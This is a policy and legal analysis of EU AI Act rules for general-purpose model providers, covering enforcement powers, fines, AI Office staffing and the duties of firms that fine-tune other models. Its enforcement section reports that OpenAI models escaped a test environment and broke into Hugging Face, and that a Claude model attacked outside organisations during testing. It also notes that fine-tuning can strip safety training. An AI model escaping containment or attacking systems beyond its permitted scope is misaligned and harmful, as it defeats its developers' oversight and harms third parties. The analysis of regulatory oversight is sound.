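The EU rules are stricter than the state laws on most points, and their penalties are much higher. A developer with a turnover of €100 billion could in theory be fined €3 billion in the EU, while California's limit is $1 million per violation. The EU rules also cover more models, because their compute threshold is ten times lower and they have no exception for companies with little revenue. For example, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would come under the EU's safety duties but not under California's duty to report on new frontier models.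 This may be true of some of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models, since Kaplan, its chief science officer, wrote that the company had trained most of them with less than 10^26 FLOP.

The EU requires less public disclosure than California. Under the Code, companies publish only summaries of their safety documents, and only where publication helps to manage the risk. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks, though they can redact material for reasons such as trade secrets and security. Someone who trusts regulators might prefer the European approach, but a journalist or researcher will learn more from the Californian documents. Transformer described an earlier version of SB 53, from July 2025, as an "even lighter touch version" of the EU's Code. That description fits the duties and penalties, but not the rules on public disclosure.

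At the federal level, the United States relies on promises. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that in September 2026 Meta and xAI joined Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI in a White House agreement that includes independent audits. Meta's objection to the Code therefore can't have been to outside checks in general. But the White House agreement has no legal force, whereas signing the Code would have given the AI Office a text to check Meta's conduct against.

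The AI Act's rules for ordinary models are lighter than its rules for high-risk systems, but the comparison is less clear for the most capable models. The maker of a CV screener, which is a high-risk system, can usually carry out its own conformity assessment. A frontier developer doesn't need one, but it has to investigate dangers that nobody yet knows how to measure well. The maximum fine is the same under both sets of rules for large companies but higher under the model rules for small ones, because only the system rules cap small companies' fines at the lower of a fixed sum and a percentage of turnover.

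### The case that the rules are too strict

Joel Kaplan predicted that the Code would "throttle the development and deployment of frontier AI models in Europe" and hold back European companies that wanted to build on them. CCIA's Boniface de Champris said the Code remained too prescriptive and put a heavier burden on companies that signed than on those that didn't.

The complaint about scope has some substance. The Act doesn't require independent evaluators, and its copyright article doesn't mention a procedure for complaints. The Commission answers that the Code describes only one way of meeting existing duties and that a company can choose another. This is a reasonable answer, but it is less reassuring to a company that expects to face extra questions if it chooses another way.

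There is less evidence for the prediction about Europe. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral all signed the Code, and Mistral, which has the most to lose from a weaker European market, called the rules manageable. According to Tech Policy Press, its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had said earlier in 2025 that Europe's main problem was its fragmented market and slow adoption of AI, not regulation. But Mensch also signed the request for a pause, so Mistral's support isn't decisive. The Code may also have delayed some products in Europe or kept them out entirely, which the list of signatories can't show.

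The complaint about legal uncertainty is fair, but the industry helped cause that uncertainty. "Reasonable efforts" is a vaguer standard than a prohibition, and it entered the third draft after companies had objected to firmer wording. Most of the lobbying papers called for flexibility, which makes a developer's duties less precise.

### The case that the rules are too weak

The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, said of the final Code that "providers got what they wanted: unilateral discretion" over the most basic parts of risk management, including how much risk is acceptable. Pour Demain warned that dangerous models could go on sale without the necessary checks, since the AI Office doesn't have to read a model report before release. Farrell called the public transparency provisions "underwhelming".

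Anthropic gave the best defence of this discretion in its July 2025 proposal for an American transparency law, which Transformer quotes. It argued that fixed government standards would do harm because "evaluation methods become outdated within months". A threshold written into the Code in early 2025 would probably have referred to tests that are now too easy for current models. The argument supports leaving the choice of tests open. It is a weaker reason for letting each company decide how much danger to the public is acceptable, because that limit doesn't go out of date in the same way and a regulator could set it in general terms.

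The Future Society and Pour Demain returned to the subject in November 2026 in an open letter to EU leaders, together with the French centre CeSIA, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. By then they were asking for full enforcement of the Act and the Code, according to a summary of the letter in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Their main criticism was that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they wanted the EU to be able to verify figures such as training compute and test results.

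Self-declaration is common in EU product law, and most Annex III systems will depend on it. It works better for products that an inspector can buy and take apart. An inspector can't tell from a chatbot's answers how much computing power was used to train it or whether the developer ran its safety tests properly. But since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a provider to reduce a risk and have a model withdrawn from the market. A company's own risk limit is therefore final only if the AI Office lacks the staff or the will to question it.

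## The 2026 Hugging Face intrusion and the first use of enforcement powers

In July 2026, shortly before these powers took effect, two OpenAI models left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic also disclosed that one of its Claude models had attacked three outside organisations during testing. Both companies had signed the Code of Practice, which lists cyberattacks and loss of human control among the risks signatories must assess.

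The Commission has questioned both companies, but by 6 December 2026 it had announced no fine and no finding that either had broken the law. The Next Web's *EU readies OpenAI and Anthropic probes over agent hacks, Bloomberg reports* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Any case about the incidents themselves will depend first on whether Chapter V covers a model that its developer is still testing.

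### Whether the Act covers a model in testing

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market or into service. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* notes that the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions and that exempt work must still comply with other EU law. On a plain reading, a developer that tests an unreleased model in a closed environment has no duties under the Act for that work, however dangerous the model is.

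Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that lawyers doubted the Commission's power to act. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) quoted Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, as saying that "the AI Act very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity." He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent's escape from a test environment as putting it into service.

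A Commission official, speaking anonymously to Euronews, agreed that the Commission wouldn't enforce the Act during testing. But the official argued that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has customers in the EU. According to Euronews, the Commission compares such an escape to a virus getting out of a laboratory.

The comparison explains why a regulator would want this power, but it isn't a legal basis for it. The exemption depends on when the work takes place, and it has no exception for work that ends up harming someone. An escape also doesn't fit the rule on real-world testing well, because the developer meant to keep the model contained. A system goes into service when someone first uses it for its intended purpose, and a break-in doesn't fit that definition.

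The Commission has better arguments. Under its 2025 guidelines, a model's life starts with its large initial training run, and providers of models with systemic risk should assess and reduce those risks from then on. The Act itself also imposes at least one duty before release. As the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* points out, the notice about a model with systemic risk is due while the provider is still developing it. If Article 2(8) removed every duty before release, no provider would have to give this early notice. Scannell's "very clearly" is therefore too strong. Still, this specific duty to give notice doesn't prove that all the safety duties in Article 55 also apply before release.

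One way to reconcile the exemption with the guidelines is to read them as requiring a provider to be able to show its early safety work once it releases the model. Testing would be exempt while it was under way, but after release the Commission could examine how the provider had assessed and contained the model during training. An escape would be evidence of how well it had done so. If the developer scrapped the model instead, Chapter V would never apply to it. This seems the best reading of the two texts, but only the Court of Justice can settle the matter.

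The answer may also depend on which models escaped. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that one of the two was OpenAI's flagship, Sol. The exemption covers work before release, so it wouldn't protect tests on a model already on sale in the EU. Euronews reported that the incidents happened before the models went on the EU market, but the exemption might still not apply. The Commission treats all versions from one large training run as the same model, so an unreleased version could count as released if an earlier version was already on sale. But if that earlier version came out before August 2025, the same reasoning would give its provider until August 2027 to comply.

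The boundary between testing and use is also becoming less clear. A developer can give an unreleased model real work, such as writing code for its own researchers, which is harder to describe as testing. The Act's exemption for purely internal use doesn't cover models with systemic risk. But the Act would still apply only if there were a connection to the EU market, which may be missing if an American company uses the model only in the United States.

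### What the Code adds

The Code of Practice addresses incidents more directly, and its signatories commit to tracking and reporting serious ones throughout a model's life, including before release. Under that wording, OpenAI had to report an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face within five days, the Code's deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, even if it happened during a test.

The Code can't extend the law, though. If Article 55 did not apply in July, a late report would break only a voluntary commitment, although OpenAI might still lose some of the trust that the Commission promises to signatories. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met the deadline, because the Code doesn't require companies to publish their incident reports.

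Other laws may apply where the AI Act doesn't. Bot Mutiny reports that a legal non-profit has sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that the intrusion violated California's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. In Europe, the Commission has withdrawn its proposal for an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to claim compensation for harm caused by AI. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's negotiators on the Act, after the incidents revived the debate about harm during testing.

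### The powers that began on 2 August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had four main powers over model providers, which it exercises through the AI Office.

| Article | What the Commission can do | When it can do it | Reported use by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and other information | When it needs them to assess compliance | Several rounds since August |
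| 92 | Evaluate a model and request access to it, including its source code | When the information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk | None |
| 93 | Request better compliance or risk reduction, or have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | When this is necessary and appropriate | None |
| 101 | Fine the provider | When the provider breaks the rules intentionally or negligently | None |

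The process normally starts with an information request, which must state its purpose and set a deadline. If the answers aren't enough, the AI Office can examine the model. It can appoint independent experts to do this and access the model through a programming interface or other technical means (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). The Scientific Panel can also prompt an evaluation by sending a formal alert about a systemic risk.

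Before requesting access or corrective measures, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider then offers to deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where a company can end an investigation by promising to change its conduct, without a formal finding that it broke the law.

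Under Article 93, the Commission can request measures to reduce a systemic risk only if its own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about that risk. Worrying documents are not enough, so the AI Office would have to evaluate a frontier model before it could use Article 93 to make OpenAI reduce such a risk. Even without an evaluation, it could fine a provider for a past breach of Article 55, but the fine wouldn't by itself make a model safer.

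### How large a fine could be

Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For an invented large company with a turnover of €40 billion, the percentage decides:

3% × €40 billion = €1.2 billion

For an invented small developer with a turnover of €20 million, the percentage gives a figure far below the fixed sum:

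3% × €20 million = €600,000

The small developer's maximum fine is therefore €15 million, which equals nine months of its turnover. The fixed sum is higher than the turnover-based figure for any company with turnover below €500 million. If the small developer had instead broken the rules for high-risk systems, its maximum would have been €600,000, because small firms face the lower of the two figures under those rules.

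Under Article 101, the maximum fine for ignoring an information request or refusing access to a model is the same as for breaching the main duties. Christoph mistakenly gives a lower maximum of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for these two failures. The error may come from Article 99, which sets those figures for giving misleading information to national authorities and to the bodies that certify products. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, is right that refusing a request is "finable on its own".

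Under Christoph's figures, the large company would risk at most €400 million by withholding a document that could expose it to a fine of €1.2 billion. Under Article 101, it risks €1.2 billion either way, so it has less to gain by withholding the document.

These are maximums, and the Commission must keep each fine proportionate to the nature, gravity and duration of the breach. A €15 million fine on the small developer would be hard to justify unless the breach were very serious. The Commission must give the provider its preliminary findings and a chance to respond before imposing a fine, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it.

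OpenAI could also argue that the Commission can't fine it for anything it did in July, because Article 101 did not apply until 2 August 2026. The argument looks strong for the Hugging Face intrusion itself. It is weaker if the company's safety or security measures remained inadequate after that date, since the Commission could treat this as a continuing breach.

### The first requests for information

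The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, but other accounts suggest later dates. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), published on 9 September and based on a Euractiv report, says the requests went out "this week". The Next Web dates the requests about the summer's incidents to October, when dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information. Mätzler's date is the most credible for the first round, since his firm dealt with the AI Office on providers' behalf. The later dates may refer to further rounds, or to when the requests became public.

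The requests had two main subjects. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright, including the public summary of training content. Selected developers of the most advanced models received questions about security and safety. Mätzler confirms that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions on Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the security requests did not go to every such developer because the Commission was already in close dialogue with some. The Commission didn't name the recipients at that stage. Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral whether they had received requests, and none had replied by the time it published its report.

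Nemko Digital lists what the Commission wanted to know from the frontier developers:

- how they protect their models and data centres, including against theft by other AI systems
- what access they give outside evaluators, and whether they act on the evaluators' safety recommendations
- how they monitor the use of their models after release

Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel on 9 October that the security questions also covered whether developers run their models in environments the models can't break out of, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). That question is directly relevant to the July intrusion, and a developer could answer it without conceding that the Act covers testing.

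The AI Office called its first letters a "simple request for information". EU competition law uses the same phrase, and there a company may decline to answer a simple request but can be fined if its answer is misleading. Article 101 doesn't make that distinction, so a provider that treated a reply as optional would take a considerable risk.

OpenAI and Anthropic had already volunteered documents about the incidents. According to Euronews, the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. In November it asked both companies for more information. According to Uuk's summary of a report by the news site Rapporteur, a Commission spokesperson said the new questions covered the number of incidents, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier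 models are becoming harder to monitor.

The question about what the companies have changed since the incidents may be the most useful one legally. It covers their conduct after the summer, when the Commission already had the power to fine them, and in their answers the companies may describe safeguards for models on the market as well as models in testing. A case based on these answers would avoid some of the legal difficulties of a case about the July intrusion alone.

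Bloomberg's sources described a broader theory, under which the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The exemption in Article 2(8) is a stronger objection to this theory than to the others. If the Commission relies on the theory, the courts will probably have to decide how far the exemption goes.

### How many people do the work

The AI Office has grown considerably, but not as fast as some of its supporters wanted. One of them is Axel Voss, the German member of the European Parliament whom Zenner advised. In *Getting serious about AI rules*, Voss (2024) counted about 85 staff in December 2024, only around 30 of whom worked on implementing the Act. He wanted more than 200 people on that task within a year.

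By July 2026 the office had 145 staff in six teams, according to a Commission official cited in Soares (2026), *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The regulation and compliance team had 34 people and the AI safety team had 38. Other counts of the safety team differ only slightly. Stan puts the unit that evaluates models at 36, and the *New York Times* put the safety unit at about 40, according to Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

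Epoch AI counted 12 developers with models above the systemic-risk threshold, though the figure is already out of date. By that count, the AI Office would have roughly three safety staff per developer. The staff have to read each company's safety frameworks, model reports and incident reports, and now the developers' answers to formal questions. The compliance team also has to cover applications, since the Digital Omnibus made the AI Office responsible for many that developers build on their own models.

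The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the AI Office, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Christoph cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Even if all the new posts went to the compliance and safety teams, the two together would have only 110 people.

The office can draw on outside help. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the Scientific Panel has 60 independent experts, and Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, advises the office on testing and evaluating models. The office has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that want to report the provider of a model they build on. These channels could help a small regulator, because an employee can reveal a problem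 that no inspector would know to look for. The panel's experts told Virkkunen in October that many incidents may go unreported.

The staff shortage limits model evaluations more than requests for information. A small team can send the same questions to 30 companies, though reading the answers takes longer. Evaluating a frontier model requires specialists who could probably earn far more at the companies they would be inspecting, and Christoph warns that few independent evaluators are qualified to help. The Commission needs an evaluation before it can request measures against a systemic risk, so the shortage also limits its use of that power, which matters most for safety.

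### Cooperation and its critics

The Commission calls technical compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice" for settling problems. In these dialogues, the AI Office talks with a provider about the provider's safety practices and asks for improvements. The Commission said it would continue them after 2 August, perhaps more intensively, and it keeps its formal powers for cases where the dialogues aren't sufficient. Mätzler, who saw the process from the companies' side, calls the supervision before August "very cooperative".

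Beginning this way makes sense because a developer knows much more about its model than the AI Office does, and it may be more open about a near miss if it doesn't expect every disclosure to lead to a fine. The Commission also had no power to do more during the first year. In October, Virkkunen said the existing rules were adequate for dealing with rogue agents (The News International, *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?*, 2026).

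The summer's incidents cast some doubt on this account. The AI Office had been holding dialogues with providers for a year by then, yet two of the best-known signatories of the Code still lost control of models in testing. That alone doesn't prove the approach failed, since no regulator can prevent every accident. Stronger evidence is that the AI Office found the documents OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered afterwards inadequate. Without its new powers, the Commission would have had to rely on what the companies chose to give it.

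Voss told a POLITICO podcast that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like, and that the Commission's working methods were unsuited to such fast-changing developments. Uuk reports the remarks and notes that Voss belongs to the same party as Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, so opposition politics doesn't explain his criticism. According to Stan, Voss and the centre-left Benifei had already joined three other members in a letter about the AI Office's resources on 18 May. Their shared complaint carries more weight because they disagree about much in digital policy.

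Small companies and campaigners also wanted faster action. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, complained in July that Europe's response to the intrusion had been "silence". That was fair at the time, but the Commission didn't yet have its formal powers. It sent its first requests about three weeks after it got them. Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". She advised the AI Office to concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models, which is sensible for an office of this size.

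In the November open letter, The Future Society, Pour Demain and others went further, urging EU leaders to ensure that the information requests lead to the "full escalation ladder", from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also argued that stronger enforcement would benefit European companies.

Four months without a fine is not unusual for the EU. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, imposed duties on the largest platforms that took effect in August 2023. According to Christoph, the Commission opened formal proceedings against X within months and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta, but none of these early cases led to a fine in the first year. If the Commission opens cases against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, it will be moving at a similar pace. However, the team enforcing the Digital Services Act was larger than the AI Act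 team and had experience from competition cases.

Politics may also be slowing the Commission down. When it fined Google €890 million under another EU law in July, President Trump threatened that the EU would pay "a very big price". The *New York Times* reported in September that von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided whether to tighten regulation, given the economic and geopolitical risks. However, American regulators are now investigating the same companies. Bot Mutiny, citing Axios, reports that the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. This makes it harder to portray the European questions as an attack on American business.

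A quick fine over the July intrusion would satisfy some critics, but it would be the easiest kind of decision to challenge in court. If the Commission lost, the judgment could put testing outside its authority for years. An evaluation of a model already on the European market would carry less legal risk and show whether the AI Office has the staff to check what developers tell it.

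## A company that builds on or retrains another firm's model

Most companies deal with Chapter V only as customers of a model provider. A Commission spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* pointed out that many EU businesses don't develop their own general-purpose models. But a customer that changes a model enough can become a provider itself. Suppose the bank with the website chatbot takes four steps, each giving it more control over the model. The table assumes that none of its uses is high-risk.

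| What the bank does | Is it the provider of a general-purpose model? | What it mainly owes |
|---|---|---|
| Buys a finished assistant for its staff | No | Support for its staff's understanding of AI |
| Builds a customer chatbot on a model it reaches over the internet | No, with rare exceptions | The same, and a notice that customers are talking to a machine |
| Fine-tunes an open-weight model for the chatbot | Only if it changes the model significantly | The same, plus model duties limited to its changes if it becomes a provider |
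| Trains its own general-purpose model | Yes, unless it uses the model only for certain internal work | The same, plus the full model duties |

### Using a bought-in assistant

At the first step the bank is only a deployer, and Chapter V doesn't apply to it. Its main legal risk comes from Article 25, which makes a company the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies such a system, or gives a high-risk purpose to a system that wasn't high-risk.

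Hacker and Holweg argue in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that a company changes ChatGPT's purpose even if it only uses it for a first screening of a few job candidates, checks the result by hand and uses no AI in the rest of the process. Once the high-risk rules apply in December 2027, the company would have the same duties as a firm that sells recruitment software.

Who has these duties may depend on how the seller markets its assistant. If the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems stand, a seller that promotes its assistant for almost any use without excluding high-risk ones would already be the provider of a high-risk system. The bank's recruiters then wouldn't be changing the assistant's purpose, so the bank would only be the deployer. If the seller had clearly excluded recruitment, the bank would become the provider.

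Article 25 also requires the original provider to cooperate with the new provider and share the necessary information, unless the original provider clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. Sellers therefore have good reason to exclude high-risk uses. A customer that ignores the exclusion takes on a provider's duties without any right to the original provider's documents.

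### Building a chatbot on a supplier's model

Next, the bank builds its customer chatbot on a model that runs on the supplier's computers. The supplier is still responsible for the model, while the bank is responsible for the system built on it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) surveys business uses and shows how much the bank's duties can vary. An agent that answers customers' questions and processes refunds has to meet the transparency duties, but it becomes high-risk if the company uses it in credit decisions.

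The parts the bank adds at this step, such as the standing instructions and the search function, don't change the model's parameters. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* proposes defining the model as only its trained parameters and architecture, which would make all of these additions part of the system.

Some suppliers let a customer fine-tune a model by uploading examples, then train the adapted copy on their own servers. The European Commission says that whether the supplier or the customer has modified the model depends on the case, and that control over the model's weights may be an important factor. If the supplier keeps the weights, it may count as the modifier even though the customer chose the data.

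The bank can also become a model's provider without training anything. Suppose a developer supplies a model to a company outside the EU and clearly rules out distribution or use in the EU. If that company builds a product on the model and sells it in the EU anyway, the Commission considers it the model's provider. It would have to provide documentation for a model it didn't build, including a summary of training data it has probably never seen. A multinational should therefore check the licence before it brings a chatbot from its American business to Europe.

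Hacker and Holweg also see a risk in branding. They would apply Article 25's rule on names to models by analogy, so a company that gave its staff an assistant built on GPT-4 and called it "PromptCompany-GPT" would become the model's provider. In their view, an invented name such as "UnicornGPT" would avoid this. The argument seems stretched, because Article 25 covers only high-risk systems and the Commission's guidelines contain no such rule. Few employees would also take an office tool's name to mean that their company had trained the underlying model.

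### Fine-tuning an open-weight model

The bank now downloads an open-weight model and trains it further on its own letters and product rules. The Act doesn't specify when this makes the bank a provider. Recital 109 says only that a modifier's duties should be limited to its modification. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company becomes the provider of a modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

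Suppose the original has 70 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The bank fine-tunes it on 1 billion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (1 × 10^9) = 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP

The bank's retraining takes about 0.007% of the computing used to train the original model. To reach one third, or 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, the bank would need to train on about 5 trillion tokens, 5,000 times as much data. At the speed the Commission assumes for an Nvidia H100, one chip could finish the bank's retraining in about ten days, while reaching one third would take 1,000 chips about seven weeks.

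The Commission accepts that few modifications may meet the criterion today and calls it "primarily forward-looking". But Hacker and Holweg cite an estimate that later training may already have accounted for 40% of all the computing behind OpenAI's o1. If one firm had supplied the first 60% and another the remaining 40%, the second would have used two thirds as much computing as the first, well over the threshold.

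A company can apply the one-third rule only if it knows or can estimate how much computing the original took. If it can't, the Commission replaces the threshold with a fixed one:

| Original model | Threshold if its computing is unknown | Tokens needed to reach it with 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary general-purpose model | One third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP | About 80 billion |
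| Model with systemic risk | One third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | About 8 trillion |

For the model in the example, which is below the upper tier, the fallback is about 60 times stricter than the normal rule. A supplier's secrecy about training compute can therefore greatly reduce how much retraining its customer can do before crossing the threshold, though the bank's fine-tuning would still use only about 1.3% of the lower threshold. The problem should be rare with open-weight models, because anyone can count the parameters and many developers publish the number of training tokens.

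The one-third rule appears not to have changed in 2026. *EU AI Act News* (2026), an update from the law firm Mayer Brown, dates the guidelines on general-purpose models to 28 April 2026 in one passage and 18 July 2026 in another, which would suggest a new edition, but the content it describes matches the 2025 text. In May 2026, the download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still gave 18 July 2025 as the publication date, so the law firm probably got the year wrong.

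### What a company owes above one third

If the bank did train the model on another 5 trillion tokens and put the result on the market, its technical documentation would only have to describe the changes, and its copyright policy and public summary would only have to cover the data it added. A bank outside the EU would also need a representative in the EU. If the bank released the model as open source, the usual exemptions would apply. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* calls the model duties manageable. That seems right for a company that can afford training on this scale.

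The start date for these duties is less clear if the original model dates from before August 2025. *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) reports that companies described the transition rules as ambiguous on this point. The original developer has until August 2027 to comply, including for its own later versions of the model. The Commission says different considerations apply when another company modifies the model, so the bank's version would probably count as new and get no extra time.

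The bank's duties are much heavier if the original model has systemic risk. Once the bank passes the one-third threshold, the Commission presumes that the modified model has systemic risk too, so the bank must notify the Commission and meet the safety duties in Article 55. The guidelines limit the bank's paperwork to its modification, but they don't limit the safety duties this way. Such a limit would be hard to apply because a test of dangerous abilities has to cover the whole model.

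Very few companies could end up in this position. If the original model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, a third of that is 10^25 FLOP, the threshold at which the Act presumes systemic risk. A company with that much computing power could train an upper-tier model from scratch.

The rule also leaves a gap just below the upper tier. Under the Commission's consultation draft of April 2025, a modifier would also have become a provider if its training pushed the combined total past 10^25 FLOP. Hacker and Holweg welcomed this because it would stop firms from avoiding the safety duties by splitting development between them. The final guidelines don't include that test for modifiers. If one firm trains a model with 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 6 × 10^23, the total exceeds 10^25, but the second firm would normally not be a provider because it added only about 6% of the original compute. A single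 developer that did all of this training would be in the upper tier.

### Small changes that create large risks

The one-third rule works well only if changing a model's risks takes a lot of computing, which it often doesn't. Hacker and Holweg point to research on "emergent misalignment", in which even minimal fine-tuning makes a model behave in significantly different and unexpected ways. Fine-tuning can also disable a model's safety training, so that it answers requests it used to refuse. Fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens would take 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a millionth of the computing used to train it originally.

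Their most serious example is an organisation that fine-tunes a model with systemic risk on hate speech from the message board 4chan. The original developer didn't create the resulting "hate bot" and may not know about it. The organisation that fine-tuned it would be far below the one-third threshold, so it wouldn't have to assess or reduce the risk. A chatbot isn't normally high-risk, so the rules for systems wouldn't require this either.

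Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third threshold and add what they call consequence scanning. The company would list what could go wrong because of its change, using an engineering method that ranks possible failures by severity, frequency and ease of detection. If the scan showed a major new risk, the company would become a provider however little computing it had used. Article 55 would apply only if the change altered systemic risk, and the ordinary model duties would apply for other serious risks.

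The test would also cover changes that involve no training. Letting a model search an ordinary company archive would normally pass, but letting it search the files of a nuclear oversight agency might not. Hacker and Holweg also considered a stricter rule, under which all fine-tuning would count as substantial until thorough tests showed otherwise. They rejected it because many companies lack the expertise to run such tests.

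The European Commission gives several reasons for basing the test on training compute. A modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute will probably have changed the model enough for authorities and customers to need new documentation. It will also have used a lot of new data, which makes a copyright policy and a summary of the training data worthwhile. If the model has systemic risk, the original provider can't reasonably foresee the effects of such a large change. The Commission made the threshold relative because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute. With a fixed threshold, the same fine-tuning job could make a company a provider if it used a large model but not if it used a small one.

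In its answers to companies' questions, the European Commission adds that the high threshold lets the vast majority of developers build on existing models without an excessive burden. The threshold also provides legal certainty. The bank can work out its position in a few minutes, whereas two competent engineers could disagree about whether a risk is "major". The bank would also be the one judging its own risk, and Hacker and Holweg themselves advise companies to avoid falling under Article 55 if they can.

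Hacker and Holweg are right that the amount of computing power used is a poor measure of danger, but their proposal would achieve less than it seems to for ordinary models. Someone who turned one into a hate bot would mainly have to describe the training data and write a copyright policy, and could then keep the bot online. The proposal would make a practical difference for models with systemic risk, because Article 55 requires their providers to reduce those risks.

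The Commission might not need a new rule for those cases. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* describes significant change as the "core materiality test" and the one-third figure as a rule of thumb. The Commission could therefore decide that a small but deliberately dangerous fine-tuning had significantly changed a model's systemic risk. However, the Commission has told companies that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when" they exceed the one-third figure, and a company that had relied on that statement could reasonably object. The Commission should say in advance that the figure doesn't protect anyone who removes the safeguards from an upper-tier model.

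Other risky changes are made to the system rather than the model, and model rules control them poorly. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* describes a Chinese case in which the developers of the app AlienChat were convicted of producing obscene material. The court blamed them rather than the model's developer because it found that the app's own components had led the model to produce the material. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot for credit assessments. Its rate of invented answers rises from 4% to 9% after its operators rebuild the collection of documents it searches, but the change doesn't trigger a new conformity assessment because the model is the same.

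Liability law may cover some of the harm. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by December 2026, treats a company as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product and puts it on the market. The company can then be liable for death, injury, damage to consumers' property and loss of their data. Hacker and Holweg want courts to apply the AI Act's idea of substantial modification here too. But the Commission's guidelines expressly don't apply to liability, so the bank can't assume that staying below one third will protect it in court.

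### Training its own model

A bank that trains a general-purpose model itself, or pays another firm to train one for it, becomes the model's provider if the model goes on the market. Most models that companies train don't qualify as general-purpose. A fraud detector performs only one task, and a language model with a billion parameters and 500 billion tokens of training data would take only 3 × 10^21 FLOP to train, far below the Commission's rule of thumb of 10^23.

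The bank might also use a supplier's large model to train its own smaller one. Hacker and Holweg would treat the result as a new model rather than a modified one, even if it behaves much like the original, so the one-third rule wouldn't apply. The bank's legal position would then depend on whether the smaller model was itself general-purpose.

Recital 97's exemption for internal use matters most to a company that doesn't release its model. The bank has no model duties if it uses its model only to summarise the minutes of internal meetings. But the Commission considers the model to be on the market if the bank uses it to answer customers, which is essential to a service for others, or to sort job applications, which affects people's rights. This applies even though nobody outside the bank can obtain the model. A model that helps the bank's programmers maintain its payment software is harder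 to classify, and the guidelines don't discuss such a case.

Under the amended Article 75, when a company makes both the model and the system, the AI Office is usually the only supervisor for both. A telecoms group that built a customer assistant on its own model would be supervised by the AI Office instead of its national authority. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026), the AI Office could inspect the group's premises, accept binding commitments from it, and fine it. The same would presumably apply to a group that became a model provider by passing the one-third threshold.

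The exceptions are broad and include products under the safety laws in Annex I, certain high-risk systems in Annex III, and systems for law enforcement, border management and the courts. Another exception covers financial institutions, so a national financial supervisor would probably remain responsible for the bank's mortgage scorer. The AI Office would supervise the model inside it, so the bank would have to deal with both authorities.

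### Whether suppliers tell their customers enough

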